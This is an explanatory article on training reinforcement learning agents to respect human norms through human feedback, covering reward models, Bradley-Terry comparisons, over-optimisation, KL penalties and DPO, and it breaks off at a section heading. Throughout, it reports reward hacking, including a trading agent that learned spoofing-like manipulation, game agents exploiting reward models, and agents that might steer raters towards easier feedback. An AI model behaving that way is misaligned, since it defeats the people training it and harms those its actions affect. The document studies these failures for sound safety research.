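# Using human feedback to make reinforcement learning agents comply with human norms

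## Why agents that act among people need human judgement in their reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Ordinarily an engineer writes the scoring formula in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training signal comes from people's judgements of the system's behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Researchers have since applied it to robots, games, image generators and, most visibly, the large language models behind chatbots. The technique also bears on the more general problem of getting a machine to behave acceptably among people when nobody can write out in full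 what acceptable behaviour is.

### A robot that earns points for speed

Picture a wheeled box the size of a picnic cooler that carries takeaway meals along a pavement full of pedestrians. It is an agent, meaning a system that observes a situation, acts, and learns from the consequences. At any moment the robot is in some state (its position and speed, and whatever its cameras pick up) and has to choose an action, such as braking or steering left. The rule that takes it from states to actions is its policy, and the policy is the thing that training changes. Each action brings a reward, a single number, and training pushes the policy towards whatever makes the rewards large over the whole trip. The usual measure for the whole trip is the return,

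$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the operator wants fast deliveries, so the robot gets 100 points on arrival and loses one for every second on the way (with $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity). A man with a pushchair is walking slowly ahead. The robot can squeeze between him and the wall and finish in 60 seconds, for a return of 40, or wait until the pavement widens and finish in 75, for a return of 25. Training therefore favours squeezing past. An engineer might add a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting someone, but squeezing past would still have the higher expected return whenever the chance of contact was below 1.5 per cent. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a pass at five centimetres from one at two metres. The reward doesn't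 account for keeping a distance, giving way or not startling people, so the trained policy does these things only when they happen to save time.

Real delivery robots are less crude than this. According to Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, robots from Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company with roughly 2,000 machines on the streets, are programmed to slow down near pedestrians and turn slightly to signal where they are going. People still complain. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a Chicago man describes having to dodge a robot while out walking with his family, and a councillor in Glendale, California, recalls a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. In Britain, the campaign group Living Streets wants a ban. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports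 that the group cites a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of people said the robots should not be on pavements, though the group gave neither the sample size nor the dates. But in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who manages the robots in Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100 of them, says that complaints of brusque treatment are "pretty infrequent". These reports don't show how often robots fail to give way, but they give a fair idea of what people mind, and a reward for speed includes hardly any of it.

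A reward is misspecified when it omits or misstates something its designers wanted, as the robot's does. An agent trained hard on such a reward may learn to reward hack, that is, to earn a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents that collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Rewards meant to help the agent learn can also create loopholes. Because success is often rare early in training, designers add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies it, but the agent may learn that behaviour without learning to succeed. For example, a robot rewarded for every metre it travels could earn a high reward by circling the block.

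*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) shows that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to behave much like a trader who is spoofing, which is illegal. Spoofing means placing orders on a market with the intent to cancel them before anyone takes them up, which gives a false impression of demand. Byrd built a simulated stock market of about a thousand trading programs and added an agent whose reward was its profit after small transaction costs. When the agent could only buy, sell or wait, it made about $400 a day. When it could also place and cancel bids just below the market price, it made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders. Byrd's spoofing detector gave this agent's behaviour an average score of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for a program written to spoof. Nobody had directed the agent to do this. Each order was acceptable on its own, and the problem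 was the sequence of orders. Because the legal definition requires intent, and regulators exempt mere recklessness, the agent may not have broken the law, but it profited at other traders' expense in the way the law exists to prevent.

### Norms, preferences and constraints

A norm is a shared legal, ethical or social standard for what people and the machines among them may, must or must not do in a given situation. Norm compliance means acting within the norms that apply, whether or not the task reward favours it.

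A preference is what someone would like. The customer would like the soup to arrive hot, and a pedestrian might like the robots better in yellow, but a robot that disappoints them wrongs neither. A robot that forces a blind man off the kerb does wrong him, and the operator cannot excuse this by saying that he did not complain. A constraint is an engineering limit that the policy must respect while training maximises reward, such as never coming within half a metre of a person. Engineers can use a constraint to express a norm, though they may do so badly. They also impose constraints that express no norm, such as a cap on a motor's temperature.

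Norms also differ from goals. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, distinguish unacceptable actions from merely ineffective ones. Their example is theft, which can lead to a desirable state, such as having a million dollars, but is still unacceptable. A robot that takes a slow route is ineffective, while one that takes a fast route through a group of toddlers may do its job very well but still behave unacceptably.

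Norms and safety overlap a good deal. Byrd gives the example of a robot that must not run over a human to reach its target sooner, which is a matter of both. Many courtesies protect people less directly, by making behaviour predictable. In Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, Navi Sunnia of the disability group Transport for All warns of a barrier that can "move into your path, stop without warning". A fright like that can lead to injury for somebody unsteady on their feet. The overlap is only partial, since a robot can jump a queue without endangering anyone, or topple over on an empty street without breaking a norm. Alkoby and colleagues try to keep norms and safety apart. They exclude actions that can do real harm from their method, arguing that these need an outright prohibition, for instance by law, and they use feedback to teach the rest. That division is hard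 to maintain on a pavement, because the same swerve can be rude to one person and dangerous to another.

The missing norms are hard to write into the robot's reward by hand because they have so many exceptions. Suppose an engineer subtracts 500 points whenever the robot comes within a metre of somebody. On a pavement two metres wide, the robot can't pass anyone without a large penalty, so its best policy may be to stop and wait for the street to empty, perhaps on the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. The engineer can add an exception for narrow pavements, but the rule must also handle the crowd outside a stadium, where people expect to brush past one another, the child who runs up to pat the robot, and the guide dog. The meaning of an action also depends on its setting. Stopping in front of a pushchair is polite, but stopping on a kerb ramp obstructs people. And because a reward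 is a number, every breach needs a numerical penalty, so someone has to decide how much frightening a pensioner should count against delivering a dinner late.

Byrd describes the same obstacle more formally. Standard methods of safe reinforcement learning work well for consequences that can be measured immediately, such as a crash. They work badly when the unwanted behaviour is imprecisely defined, looks like the desired behaviour, arises from a sequence of acceptable steps, or lies outside the task. In Byrd's market, whether a handful of orders counts as spoofing depends on how they are arranged. Norms also vary from place to place. Alkoby and colleagues treat them as relative to a team or community, so whether a robot should push forward or wait its turn in a line depends on local custom. Written rules can cover some of what an agent needs to learn, but the rest requires human judgement.

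### From recognising a breach to a reward

People are much better at recognising a breach of a norm than at defining one. A pedestrian who watches a few seconds of video in which a robot cuts across an old man's path will say at once that it should have waited, although she could not have listed beforehand the distances and speeds that make this a breach. But she cannot watch everything. If Serve's 2,000 robots each worked an eight-hour day, they would produce 16,000 hours of behaviour daily. A model that learns from a sample of people's verdicts can predict their verdicts on the rest, fast enough to be used in training the agent. Its predictions can then supply the part of the reward that the engineer was unable to write.

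The second half of Byrd's experiment is a small test of whether a learned judge can do that job. Byrd multiplied the agent's reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector's score,

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ runs from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1. A trade that looked like certain spoofing thus earned nothing. The average score fell from 0.76 to 0.07, and the agent still made about $20,000 a day. In a variant, Byrd left the reward alone and used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely at the moment of choice; that brought the score down to 0.04, with a profit of about $22,000.

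Byrd's result is limited in two ways. The detector learned from examples generated by Byrd's own spoofing program, so the experiment used no human judgements. The same detector was also used to both train and grade the agent, as Byrd acknowledges. The other traders' losses give some reason for suspicion. The high-frequency traders whom spoofing hurts lost about $85,000 a day alongside the supposedly reformed agent, far less than the $757,000 they lost alongside the unrestrained agent, but much more than the under $2,000 they lost alongside an honest one. These losses leave open whether the reformed agent had found a legitimate strategy or a form of manipulation that the detector missed.

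The variant also weakens the argument's conclusion slightly. If a learned judge can veto actions as well as score them, then human judgement is still necessary, but the reward is only one of several places to include it. Including it in the reward changes the policy itself, so the robot learns to approach a crowded corner slowly, well before there is any single action to veto.

Human feedback depends on the rater, the person whose judgement goes into training. She has to see the breach, and a camera on the front of the robot will not show her the cyclist who braked hard behind it. She also has to be right. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers dispute how far RLHF solves the problem of misaligned rewards, partly because an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to influence its teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. And she has to speak for the people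 whom the robot affects. A fit young rater may think a forty-centimetre gap ample where someone in a wheelchair would be stuck. In an answer quoted by Business Matters, the British transport minister Simon Lightwood said that a key part of the planned trials of pavement robots would be understanding the impact on pedestrians, "particularly the most vulnerable groups". Those groups are a minority in any random sample of raters, and even people with equal standing to judge will disagree.

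### What people's own behaviour can teach

An agent can also learn from what people do, which requires no verdicts from them. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, which are recordings of someone performing the task, and infers a reward that would explain them. For example, a robot could use a month of recordings of human couriers to infer what they were trying to achieve. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with this approach. One is that the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, but the others matter more for norms.

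Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless. Setting every reward to zero makes all policies equally good, including the recorded one, but that is easy to rule out. Other rewards favour the same behaviour on the recorded streets but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the couriers walk down the middle of a wide pavement, a metre clear of everybody. A reward for distance from people would explain this, and so would a reward for distance from walls. On a narrow, busy pavement, the first would make the robot hang back, while the second would send it straight down the middle. More recordings help only if they include streets where the possible rewards lead to different behaviour. Someone who can question people has an advantage because she can construct such a case and ask about it.

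Good demonstrations may also not exist, because no person has the body of a knee-high robot on wheels. A courier on foot gives way by catching a stranger's eye, saying sorry and turning sideways in a doorway. A robot without a face or shoulders can learn little from a recording of this about how it should give way.

People may also want a machine to act differently from themselves. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that students would not recognise their own driving. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday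 use and similarity to their own driving, and the researchers scored how defensive each style was from measures such as the distance to the car in front. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). Most students did not notice this difference. In each situation, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which one that was.

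The p-value probably makes the result look stronger than it is, since the test pools some sixty choices from only fifteen people. The difference was also significant in just two of the four situations. Later work with better equipment supports the result, however. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) put 42 people in a high-fidelity simulator with a moving cabin. Ten dropped out because of motion sickness, and the remaining 32 tended to prefer a more passive style. The study could not confirm that people like a car that imitates their own driving. However, in the research behind Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, people who already trusted AI and self-driving cars did want a car that drove like them.

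These are all passengers' preferences, and they leave out other people affected by the driving, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. But the difficulty also applies to norms, where it is if anything worse. Many drivers who follow too closely would agree that they shouldn't, and an agent that learns by copying them will tailgate too.

Observed behaviour can still teach researchers a lot when they also know which encounters went well, as *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) shows. In this study, 96 adults played a short game in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points, lost some by changing speed, and gained 50 by crossing first. A collision erased both scores and took 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.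 The researchers sorted 3,456 games, each about six seconds long, by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the high-scoring games from the low-scoring ones.

They found three regularities. In good games the outcome became predictable early. To measure this they trained a model to forecast, moment by moment, the probability $p_i$ of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision), and computed the entropy

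$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is near zero when one outcome is almost certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. The players' attitudes were also complementary. On a scale of angles from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, the two players' angles in a good game soon summed to about 90°, one pressing on while the other held back. Finally, the player with the advantage, whether in position, speed or a lower penalty for crashing, tended to go first.

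Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model and distilled its decisions into a small policy fast enough to play against people in real time. The combined score of policy and person was nearly four times that achieved with a policy without the principles, and 43 per cent above that of two humans. It was only 12 per cent above the score achieved with a policy whose instructions put avoiding collisions first. When the programs played each other, policies that directly imitated the human games did worse than the one with the principles. The policy trained on only the best human games did worse than those trained on a mixture, which the researchers attributed to the lack of recoveries from bad starts in its training games. Reinforcement learning agents did poorly when trained on the task reward alone, but did well when the principles were added to the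 reward as terms.

From this Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but four small imitators in a keyboard game are weak evidence for so strong a claim. The more useful contrast may be that the imitators only copied behaviour, whereas the researchers compared good encounters with bad ones, which required a judgement of every encounter. Here those judgements came from the scoring rule, which also shaped the resulting norm. Pedestrians stood to lose more in a crash, and even from an equal start the vehicle was more likely to go first, so under the third principle priority goes to the party with less to lose. On a real pavement, the robot would then go ahead while the old woman waited, which few people would consider polite. People's behaviour in such encounters reflects what they tolerate as well as what they approve of, and recordings alone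 do not separate the two. Somebody has to ask them, and about the simplest question is which of two behaviours was better.

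## Turning people's comparisons into a reward

Researchers had been training simple agents on people's ratings and rankings for some years when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to agents built on large neural networks. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the team, from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge a tiny sample of it and trained a model on those judgments to evaluate the rest.

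For the delivery robot, the procedure would go roughly like this. The robot's policy, random at first, drives it around a simulated street. Software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recordings and shows them to a rater. She marks one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict her answers from what the robot observed and did at each step. The reward model's output replaces the engineer's scoring formula, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase it. The changed policy takes the robot into new situations, and the rater's answers about clips from these situations correct the reward model's predictions there. All these steps run at the same time until training ends.

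Raters compare pairs of clips instead of scoring each one, because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. The reward model learned more from a longer clip but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which raters didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening. They told raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. This is sensible for a video game but awkward for norms that depend on what the agent did earlier. No single order from Byrd's spoofing agent broke a rule, and a second and a half of a robot standing on a kerb ramp looks the same whether it has just stopped or has been in the way for a minute.

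### From an answer to a score

The reward model assigns a score $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each step of a clip, where $o_t$ is what the agent observed and $a_t$ what it did. Adding up the steps gives the clip's score, $S$. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

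Suppose the robot waits for a pedestrian in one clip, which scores 1.2, and brushes past her in the other, which scores 0.2. The scores differ by 1, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer the first clip with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent.

People also press the wrong key. Under the formula, the chance of choosing the lower-reward clip approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired rater makes mistakes about as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. Half of those favour each clip, so the prediction falls from 73 per cent to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or 71 per cent.

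Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the answers it has collected as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\big(\mu_1 \log \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[2 \succ 1]\big),$$

summed over all the comparisons. If the rater chose clip 1, then $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If she called it a tie, both are one half. For the robot's two clips, the possible answers cost the following:

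| Rater's answer | Loss at 71% (with random answers) | Loss at 73% (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting was better | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Brushing past was better | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| Equally good | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Can't tell | none (pair discarded) | none (pair discarded) |

A vote for waiting pushes the two scores further apart, while a vote for brushing past pushes them together and, if enough raters agree, reverses their order. A tie pulls the scores towards equality, where its loss would reach its minimum of 0.69. The allowance for random answers makes little difference here, but it matters a lot for pairs whose scores are far apart. At a gap of 10, one careless keystroke would produce a loss of 10 without the allowance and 3 with it, so a single slip can't move the scores very far. The allowance doesn't protect against mistakes that many raters share.

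Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their normalised scores. Each model learned from its own random sample of people's answers, so an accident in the data that skewed one would not necessarily skew the others. To choose which pairs people would compare, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most, since an answer that all three already predict correctly adds very little information. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it brought no improvement and slowed down the updating of the reward model.

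### Better, but not acceptable

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Add a constant $c$ to the score of every step, and two clips of $k$ steps each gain the same amount, $kc$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_1 + kc}}{e^{S_1 + kc} + e^{S_2 + kc}} = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 therefore fit the raters' answers exactly as well as −3.8 and −4.8, or 101.2 and 100.2. More comparisons of equal-length clips won't show which pair is right, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the difference between the clips.

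Comparisons rank behaviours but don't set a minimum standard for the agent, which is a serious gap for norm compliance. Suppose a rater sees one clip in which the robot passes an old man at five centimetres and another in which it passes him at ten. She will choose the second, and the reward model will learn that ten is better. She may well think that both were disgraceful, but none of her four possible answers lets her record that.

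In practice, engineers put the zero wherever it is convenient. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to average zero, noting that the data don't determine where zero should be. Later work on language models often sets the average score of the untrained starting policy to zero. A score above zero therefore means only that the behaviour is better than the average of some collection, and it can still be poor if that collection came from a robot moving at random.

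The choice of zero point for the reward can also change what the agent learns. If every episode lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But the robot's trip ends when it delivers the soup, so it earns more by dawdling if ordinary steps score above zero. If they score below zero, each extra second lowers its total, and it goes back to squeezing past pushchairs. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all episodes a fixed length, though they did so because an episode that stops when a robot falls over reveals part of the task. On a real street, somebody would have to choose the zero point by hand, or ask raters a separate question about what is acceptable and learn a cost function from the answers.

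### What the comparisons taught

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged "hopper" travel to the right, 700 comparisons by people brought the agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. They then tried seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons for each, and the results were less consistent. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat the standard method because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only once the car has been passed. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* reports that the method failed on Qbert and Breakout. Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours per task, and DeepMind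 estimates that they saw about 0.1 per cent of what the agent did.

These experiments are better evidence about how much human effort the method takes than about how well it captures human judgement. For the hopper, for instance, the researchers told raters to prefer whichever robot moved its centre further to the right and to break ties by height, so the raters were more or less applying a formula by eye. The researchers also ran each task only once with human raters, but several times with a program that compared clips by their true score.

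The more interesting trials taught behaviour that the original scores did not reward. The hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, the researchers wanted the car to stay level with the traffic, even though the game awards points for passing it. About 1,300 comparisons produced an agent that kept almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

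Driving with the flow of traffic resembles a norm because it concerns how the agent behaves towards others, it conflicts with the task's own reward, and people recognise it at once. But the example is very small. The researchers did the rating themselves and offered videos as proof, and the other cars were part of a 1980s video game, so the agent's driving affected no one. A hand-written reward might also have produced the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call it unclear how to write a reward for either the backflip or the driving, yet OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a reward for the backflip that took two hours to write and worked, if less elegantly. For the driving, a programmer with access to the game's internal state could probably penalise every change of position between cars. On a real pavement, a programmer would have no such state to use, so human feedback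 would save more work, but the experiment didn't test that.

### When the feedback stops

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agents performed badly, and some behaved very oddly. In Pong, a kind of table tennis, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The raters had only compared clips of a nearly random player. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no rater had judged. The reward model overestimated the reward in some of these, and training steered the policy towards them.

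Collecting more feedback before training doesn't prevent reward hacking, as Ibarz and colleagues showed with nine Atari games. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did significantly better in no game, even though a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In three games they did much worse, and their true score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed. The first agents had trained while the reward model was still being updated. When one of them found a trick that raised the predicted reward but not the score, the trick appeared in new clips, those clips lost their comparisons, and the reward model was corrected. A frozen model could not be corrected this way. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, though in most of their experiments the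 "rater" was a program that read the game's true score and so never overlooked a trick.

Continuous feedback is laborious, however, and researchers soon moved away from it after applying the method to language models. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a piece of text, and the starting policy is a model that already writes fluently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four continuations of a story. Raters preferred the text of a model trained with 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 86 per cent of the time. Collecting fresh feedback during training made no difference to this task, but it did improve summaries of articles. It also meant that a fault in any part of the system halted everything, and that a careless rater's answers might enter the reward model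 before anyone noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, with each batch of comparisons used to fit a reward model that is then frozen while the policy trains. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this approach. Because the policy trains against a frozen reward model in each batch, researchers have to judge how long training can safely continue.

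### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of over-optimisation. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised text against the small models while tracking the gold score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ replies and keeping the one that the small model scores highest. Both methods led to over-optimisation, in which the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

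To say how hard a policy has been optimising, Gao and colleagues measured how far it had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

It is zero for identical policies. If the robot starts out waiting half the time and ends up waiting nine times out of ten, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

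$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ governs how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. Both differ between methods. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

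Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky noise, but quality would never decline. With equal variance in the gold score and the noise, for example, half of every apparent gain would be real. Since quality does fall after the peak, either the noise is not well-behaved or the reward model errs more systematically as the policy drifts into unfamiliar behaviour.

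Gao and colleagues measured the gap between two models, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that refitting the reward model on updated feedback, the remedy that worked so well in Atari, slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

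Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much drift a given supply of comparisons can support. In their idealised model, the true scores of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the gain cannot exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

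where $p$ is the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Up to $K = \log(pM)$ more drift can buy more quality. Beyond it, drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes this an expensive limit to raise. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million only doubles the useful drift, from 6.9 to 13.8, and lifts the largest possible gain by about 41 per cent.

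Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit the theory well. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality, even when noise reversed a third of the answers. (For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm did about as well.) However, the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model instead of human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, as a developer would. For norms, a further worry is that even a million comparisons may include few or no examples of rare situations, such as meeting a guide dog on the pavement.

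### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually respond to over-optimisation by making drift costly. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score,

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the situation, $y$ the behaviour and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty equals $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. It keeps the policy near behaviour of the kind that raters have judged, and it kept Ziegler and colleagues' stories coherent, since a model that chases a happiness score without restraint ends up producing gibberish. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

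The policy that does best under this penalty has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot starts out waiting and brushing past equally often, and the scores are again 1.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$ it will end up waiting 73 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ practically always. Now suppose the reward model has the two scores the wrong way round. The same arithmetic has the robot brushing past 73 per cent of the time, or practically always. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, derives the general result: between two outputs that were equally likely at the start, the learned reward alone decides.

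A good starting policy helps. If the robot already waits 99 times in 100, the reversed scores with $\lambda = 1$ reduce that only to 97. With $\lambda = 0.1$, however, it will brush past more than 99 times in 100. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training on automatically checked answers, makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. It guarantees little reward hacking only if the starting policy seldom hacks and the permitted drift is small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that, with a mediocre starting policy, a strong penalty keeps the agent mediocre and a weak one lets it exploit the reward model's errors.

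Experiments with the penalty have had mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. A penalised policy had no better gold score than an unpenalised one at the same distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the penalty with a bonus for varied output that makes no reference to a starting policy. It finds that training was stable with the penalty but fragile and unpredictable across model sizes with the bonus. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces $\pi_0$ with the current policy. This worked better than holding the penalty fixed or gradually weakening it, perhaps because the policy then stays close to the region where the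 reward model was most recently found to be reliable.

Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it, and argues that maximising a wrong reward over a smaller space is still maximising a wrong reward, so the effort should go into correcting the reward. The argument seems right, but the runs are weak support for dropping the penalty here. In those runs, models were trained to reason, and the clearest example used rule-based rewards, which rely on answers a program can check, whereas no program can check whether a robot was considerate to a pensioner. A reward model learned from comparisons will have errors that nobody has found yet, and some limit on drift gives developers time to find them.

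### Training on comparisons directly

The formula for the best penalised policy also suggests a short cut. It can be solved for the reward,

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

so that any policy implies the reward for which it would be optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) exploits this to do without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both behaviours answer the same situation. What remains is a loss on the policy itself,

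$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}, \qquad h = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the behaviour that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one she rejected. If the robot began by waiting half the time and now waits 73 per cent of the time, then with $\lambda = 1$ the implied gap $h$ is 1 and a vote for waiting costs 0.31, as it did when a reward model supplied the scores. The method, DPO for short, is simpler to build and more stable to train, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and the limit on drift survives in the comparison with $\pi_0$.

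Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the quality of language models trained this way, and found that as the models moved further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell along the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on crude features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline. Removing the separate reward model evidently doesn't remove its errors, because the policy now contains an implicit reward model fitted to the same limited set of comparisons.

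DPO also leaves the zero point of the reward undefined. $Z(x)$ drops out because the two behaviours share it, just as a constant added to every score would. The loss depends only on how much the policy's odds of choosing one behaviour over the other have changed since the start of training. If both clips show the robot crowding the old man off the pavement, training still shifts the odds towards the gentler one.

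## Learning prohibitions separately from goals

A rater who thinks both ways of passing the old man are disgraceful needs a way to record that, and training has to treat her judgment as more than another preference. Researchers usually ask raters a separate question about harm and fit a second model, called a cost model, to the answers. The cost model scores how seriously a behaviour breaches a safety norm. Researchers then train the agent to maximise reward while keeping its cost within a limit.

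### The price of a breach

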